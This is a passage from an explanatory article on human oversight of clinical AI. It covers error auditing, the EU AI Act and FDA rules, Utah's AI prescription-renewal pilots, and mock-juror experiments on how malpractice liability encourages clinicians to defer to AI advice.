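An audit can reveal a decline that no individual clinician would notice. Suppose an AI triages 10,000 patients a week and makes a dangerous error with 1% of them. Auditors who check 500 random cases each week will find about 5 such errors if they recognise them all. If the rate rises to 3%, they will find about 15. An alarm set at 10 errors would go off in about 3% of weeks before the rise and 93% of weeks after it. A clinician who sees 20 of these patients a week would encounter, on average, three dangerous errors every five weeks instead of one, and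 could easily put that down to bad luck.

The alarm comes too late for some patients. In the first week after the decline, the AI would make about 300 dangerous errors instead of 100. On-the-loop monitoring therefore suits reversible decisions, such as a routine referral, much better than a decision to send a patient with chest pain home.

Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, explain what a hospital should measure under each arrangement. They recommend starting with silent deployment, in which the AI runs on real patients but nobody sees its output. This shows how accurate the AI is locally, how many alerts it would produce, and whether it does worse for some groups of patients, but it can't show whether using the AI improves care.

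Once the AI handles cases on its own, the most important measurement is whether it escalates the right ones to a person. Auditors have to sample the cases it did not escalate, because errors it made with high confidence will be among them. They should record how long each error took to find and whether anyone could still correct it by then. They also need to measure the work left for staff, since an AI that escalates half of its cases may save little time.

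Accuracy can be misleading once staff act on an AI's predictions. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 40 of them would do so without help. If early treatment prevents half of those cases, only 20 patients deteriorate, and the share of flags that appear correct falls from 40% to 20%. A hospital that judged the model by that figure might switch off a system that was working well. To avoid this, Poursoltan and colleagues recommend comparing patients with and without the combined system of AI and staff response, ideally by randomising them. If that is impossible, a hospital can introduce the AI in stages and compare departments.

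Auditors also can't assume that the human is right whenever the human and the AI disagree. In one study that Poursoltan and colleagues cite, generative AI extracted quality measures from hospital records, and the human reviewers were wrong in nearly half of the cases where they disagreed with it. Even so, Poursoltan and colleagues expect that many uses of AI should keep a human in the loop permanently, and they do not treat automation as the goal.

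### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26(2), the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends training staff not to blindly accept an AI's output or reflexively dismiss it.

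That is good advice, but awareness alone is not enough. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment knew that their AI was sometimes wrong and still made both mistakes.

Article 14 of the AI Act does not require a clinician to approve each output. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* applies the Act to a system that rules out some prostate MRI scans by itself. It concludes that the system should send uncertain scans to a radiologist, that users must be able to override its decisions, and that the hospital needs stricter local monitoring because the system is partly autonomous. The EU's separate medical device regulation does not specifically require human oversight.

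These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

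In the United States, federal law encourages review indirectly. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients doesn't qualify. Under guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) no longer intends to regulate otherwise exempt software just because it offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate.

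The exemption depends on whether clinicians could check the advice, not on whether they check it or check it well. The glaucoma scorecard was easy to check, but optometrists accepted most of its errors.

The FDA is considering a new framework for AI-enabled devices, according to Bettelheim. Device makers want any monitoring requirements to reflect how risky a product is, while hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do the monitoring. If neither side does it, the clinician's review will remain the main safeguard by default.

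### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has begun letting an AI make some medical decisions without a clinician's approval. In January 2026, the state signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews routine prescriptions for chronic conditions. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) reports that the programme covers about 190 common medicines, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and thyroid disease. State and federal laws don't technically allow an AI to renew prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

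Physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. If they find no dangerous errors, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2% of renewals. That assumes they notice every error. If they notice only half, the upper limit doubles to 2.4%. The early review can catch an AI that is often wrong, but it can't rule out rarer errors. Detecting those would require continued auditing.

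Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot in April 2026, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) defended the pilot the next day. In May, the state considered whether to require Doctronic to have access to the health record kept by the patient's usual clinic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers the benefits of that access relative to the information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is fair because a clinician who approves a renewal without opening the chart adds no knowledge that the AI lacks.

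*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the state also had pilots with the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on to the experiment.

Renewing a prescription is an easier decision than most of those in the triage and referral experiments, because a clinician has already chosen the drug. Good results in Utah would therefore provide little evidence about whether an AI should decide who needs an ambulance.

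### How malpractice suits could reward deference

A clinician who overrides an AI and is wrong may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on experiments with mock jurors by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, which first appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists being sued, one for missing a brain bleed and the other for missing lung cancer. Researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. In one, nobody used AI. In the others, an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants learned how often the AI made errors.

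| Brain-bleed case | Mock jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors knew its error rate | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung-cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Jurors were more lenient if they knew the AI's error rate. A lawyer could therefore reduce the penalty by telling them how often the AI raises false alarms, if the hospital or developer has measured that rate.

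The participants individually judged short written cases, whereas real jurors deliberate together and hear from experts. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial. The radiologist was wrong in every version, so the experiment can't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed an AI's false alarm and harmed a patient with unnecessary surgery.

In an experiment run in 2023 and 2024, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues asked 2,808 people to judge a doctor who chose a chemotherapy dose after consulting the hospital's AI (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The AI recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor accepted or rejected its advice. The patient was harmed in every case. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

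| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Agreed | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Disagreed | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Agreed | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Disagreed | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

For the same dose, every group rated the doctor as more reasonable when the AI had agreed, although two of the six differences could be due to chance. Among Americans, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave. The German physicians' answers matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer first ran this experiment with 2,000 US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), and the new US results closely match theirs.

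Fear of a lawsuit could change how radiologists use AI. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that radiologists, weighing missed disease against unnecessary follow-up, recommend follow-up when the probability of disease is above 33%. If radiologists gave a miss 30% more weight after an AI had flagged it, in line with the rise from 56% to 73% in the brain-bleed case, the threshold would fall to about 28%. It would fall much further for a radiologist who worried only about being sued, because the patient and the insurer bear most of the cost of an unnecessary scan.

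This pressure affects how radiologists handle the AI's false alarms more than how they handle the tumours it misses. They still have every reason to report a missed tumour, but dismissing a false alarm becomes legally risky, even though sparing patients unnecessary tests is one of the most useful things a reviewer can do. A radiologist who orders a scan after every flag is formally in the loop but adds almost nothing to the AI's positive findings.

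Hospitals could reduce the risk by having radiologists read each scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. In a second experiment by Bernstein's group, 282 mock jurors considered the same missed brain bleed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's flag already visible, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it before and after seeing the flag. But the extra reading takes time, and physicians in the heart-sound study who formed a view before seeing the AI's answer were no better at resisting its errors. A hospital might therefore adopt double reading because it looks careful to a jury, without making its patients safer.

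The AMA wants new laws to shield physicians from liability when AI products injure patients despite being used as intended. The laws would place liability on developers and vendors, and on hospitals and insurers that require the use of a particular AI. This would help doctors who followed bad advice. But unless the laws also covered doctors who rejected advice for good reason and turned out to be wrong, following the AI would become even safer by comparison, and doctors would have less reason to challenge it.
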